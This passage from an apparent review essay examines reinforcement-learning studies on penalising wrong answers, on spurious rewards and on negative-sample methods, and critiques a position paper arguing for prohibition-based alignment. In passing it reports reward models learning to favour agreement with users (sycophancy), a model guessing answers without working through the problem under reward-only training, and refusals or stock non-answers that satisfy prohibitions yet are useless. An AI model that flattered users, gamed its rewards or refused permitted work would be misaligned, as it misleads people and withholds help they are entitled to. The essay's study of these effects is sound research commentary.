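Penalties alone recovered most of the improvement in mathematics for both models, so the result isn't limited to Qwen. They achieved nothing on the puzzles, where rewards alone helped a good deal. Wu and colleagues conclude that penalties work when a model is already strong at the task, as measured by Pass@k. But they class Llama as weak in mathematics, and penalties worked there too, so a model may need only moderate ability.

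Penalising wrong answers isn't always enough, even with a strong model. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen-based models for 300 steps. Penalties alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but less than penalties and rewards together. On a model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, using either alone damaged performance. With penalties alone, Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and ended up writing garbled characters. Tang and colleagues attribute this to penalties repeatedly moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. With rewards alone, the same model began guessing answers without working through the problem.

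Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of training with penalties alone. Adding rewards at a tenth of the weight of penalties prevented this. Tang and colleagues got their best validation results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards at half the weight of penalties. The right ratio probably depends on the model and the data, but both experiments favour keeping some reward.

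### Gains from uninformative rewards

Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the reward carries no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards and raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and wrong-label rewards or got worse.

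Part of the explanation may be that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while reasoning, without running it. It was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't, and training raised the frequency of this behaviour from 65% to over 90%. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clipping, which can strengthen behaviour that was already common even when the rewards are random.

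Another possibility is that the test questions were in the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards other than correct ones changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points. But Wu and colleagues found that random rewards also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.2% to 53.6% on a set of invented operations that showed no sign of contamination. The review considers the question open.

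Zhu and colleagues did not test random penalties, so some of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 12.5-point gain on MATH might have occurred without any information about correctness. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in mathematics from 40.8% to 57.5%, a gain more than half as large as that from penalising wrong answers. For Llama, random rewards lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 26.8%, whereas penalties raised it to 36.9%. The penalties therefore did provide some information about correctness, but results on Qwen alone exaggerate how much.

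The starting model matters for every kind of reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to pretraining checkpoints and found that early ones barely improved with either correct or random rewards.

### Which wrong answers, and which parts of them

A wrong answer may be an obvious blunder or a convincing argument with one bad step. The February 2026 paper *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* tests whether convincing ones teach more. Its researchers reversed the usual reward to train a model that writes well-formed, persuasive solutions with wrong answers. They then used DPO to train other models to prefer their own correct solutions to these. All the models had already been through reinforcement learning, and the table gives their average scores on seven benchmarks:

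| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 39.4 | 32.1 | 24.5 |
| Then DPO, ordinary wrong answers | 38.9 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| Then DPO, convincing wrong answers | 39.9 | 32.7 | 24.8 |

Convincing wrong answers added only 0.2 to 0.6 points, less than the 2.03% reported in the paper's abstract and small enough to be due to chance. The harm from ordinary wrong answers is more notable, especially for the 3-billion-parameter model. Every pair contained a correct solution, so the experiment didn't test how well convincing wrong answers work by themselves.

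Accurate labels mattered more. When the researchers stopped requiring the rejected solutions to be wrong and applied DPO directly to the original 7-billion-parameter model, its mathematics average fell to 27.0, below both the 33.3 it had scored before any training and the 34.5 it reached with the full method.

Even when the final answer is correctly labelled as wrong, the penalty can fall on correct steps. Suppose Alice has three apples, buys two and gives one away. A solution that works out 3 + 2 = 5 and then adds one instead of subtracting it gets the wrong answer, and the correct sum is penalised along with the mistake. *ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the penalty on tokens whose internal representations resemble those in correct solutions. With Qwen3-4B, it averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 52.1% for Zhu and colleagues' weighted combination and 53.1%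 for GRPO.

The problem is worse for agents that take many steps. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times. They counted a search as probably right if every document it returned had also turned up in a successful attempt. By this measure, about 44% of the intermediate steps that training penalised in Qwen2.5-7B were probably right. Penalties outweighed rewards for nearly all of training, and the model's output collapsed into garbled text and repetition after 58 of 205 training steps. When the researchers reduced the penalties on good steps and balanced penalties with rewards, the model didn't collapse, and its average score rose from 49.2 to 56.7.

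*Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) does not use labels on final answers. It conditions a copy of the model to produce flawed reasoning and applies an unlikelihood penalty to the tokens that a gating mechanism identifies as flawed. The method outperformed existing ones on seven mathematics benchmarks. The model must already be able to tell good reasoning from bad to some extent, so the method depends on prior ability in the same way that Zhu and colleagues described.

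### The argument for learning what people reject

Cheng (2026) builds a general theory on results like these in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper published in March. Cheng argues that alignment research should focus on what people reject instead of what they prefer.

A labeller's choice between two answers depends on who is asking, what they need, and qualities such as detail and tone that affect one another. A comparison reduces all of this to one bit. A reward model may then learn something simpler that tends to accompany approval, such as agreement with the user. Cheng thinks the signal itself is flawed, so more comparisons could not fix the problem.

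On this account, errors are discrete, independent of one another and checkable, and they are errors in every context. Developers could in principle list them all. Each prohibition rules out some answers and lets none back in, so after enough prohibitions every remaining answer is roughly acceptable. Cheng draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that one counterexample can refute a general claim but no number of confirming cases can prove it.

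### Whether errors have these properties

In the mathematics experiments, the same program identifies both right and wrong answers, using the same amount of computation, so the experiments don't show that errors are easier to check than successes. Popper's asymmetry applies to general claims such as "this model never gives dangerous advice", which a single bad answer refutes. It doesn't apply to individual solutions, because a valid proof confirms a solution as firmly as a counterexample refutes one.

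Errors can be hard to identify outside mathematics. OpenAI found this with its label for "potentially harmful" text, which it abandoned. Many of the search agents' penalised steps were probably sound.

Some answers are wrong in every context, such as naming Paris as the capital of Germany. But Cheng's list of prohibitions also includes revealing private information, and whether a home address is private depends on who asks. A model that gives the address to a stranger breaches the owner's privacy, but it helps the owner by putting the address at the top of their own letter.

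Cheng says that prohibitions never conflict, which is plausible as long as the model may always decline, since by refusing it reveals nothing private and says nothing false. Conflicts begin when developers also prohibit unhelpful refusals. For example, someone who asks how many painkillers are dangerous may be a worried parent or a person considering suicide. A rule against withholding safety information then conflicts with a rule against helping with self-harm, and choosing between them requires the same judgement about context that makes preferences difficult.

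Unless a rule forbids unhelpful answers, many of them are permitted. A model asked for the capital of France could reply that water contains hydrogen. That reply contains no malware, invented citation, private data or false statement, so it breaks none of the four prohibitions in Cheng's example. A developer could add a rule against irrelevant answers, then one against relevant but vague answers, and so on, but each new rule brings back more of the judgement about what makes one answer better than another. The blanks and stock refusals in Yao and colleagues' unlearning experiments are real examples of harmless but useless answers.

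Models learn from examples of answers, and the number of wrong answers is infinite even if the list of rules is finite. Suppose a question has 1,000 equally likely answers and only one is right. Learning that a particular answer is wrong provides about 0.0014 bits of information, while learning which one is right provides about ten. If 999 answers were acceptable and one harmful, the figures would be reversed. Cheng's claim that negative labels carry more information than positive ones is therefore true only when bad answers are rare. The difference between mathematics and the logic puzzles in Wu and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern.

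Training also lowers the probability of some answers and so raises the probability of others, possibly including answers that earlier training had suppressed. It doesn't remove answers one at a time from a permitted set. The garbled output from Qwen3-8B-Base is hard to reconcile with the idea that such a set only gets better as penalties accumulate.

### The cited successes

Most of Cheng's evidence comes from methods that used more than prohibitions. Zhu and colleagues needed capable models and a program to check the answers. Distributional dispreference optimisation relied on harmless answers generated by the model, and KTO used good examples as well as bad ones.

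Constitutional AI, which Cheng presents as a template, is Anthropic's 2022 method for training a model with written principles. Its reinforcement learning stage also used comparisons. To judge harmlessness, a language model, rather than a person, chose the better of two answers according to a principle, and these choices trained a preference model. Human comparisons still supplied the signal for helpfulness.

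Cheng also credits Constitutional AI with making Claude less sycophantic, citing Sharma and colleagues, but Claude 1.3 was one of the five assistants they found to be sycophantic.

The theory predicts that more capable models should be better at identifying what to leave out, and so give shorter, denser answers. This can be tested, and Tang and colleagues' results give an early reason to doubt it. In their work, penalties alone made mathematical solutions longer and rewards alone made them shorter, though the pattern might not hold for everyday answers.

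### A narrower role for prohibitions

Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone are "inherently positive" and may be hard to describe as a list of errors. Cheng proposes using negative constraints for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and preference learning for the rest.

This division of labour is easier to defend than the claim that prohibitions are better in general. Penalising a model's own mistakes can provide much of the benefit of full reinforcement learning, with less loss of variety, if the model already gives good answers fairly often and a labeller or program can check an error without judging the whole answer. Some reward for correct answers still makes training more stable. Marking factual errors separately might also reduce sycophancy, because labellers would no longer have to weigh truth against pleasantness in one choice. However, a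 labeller who shared the user's mistake would still mark the correction as wrong.
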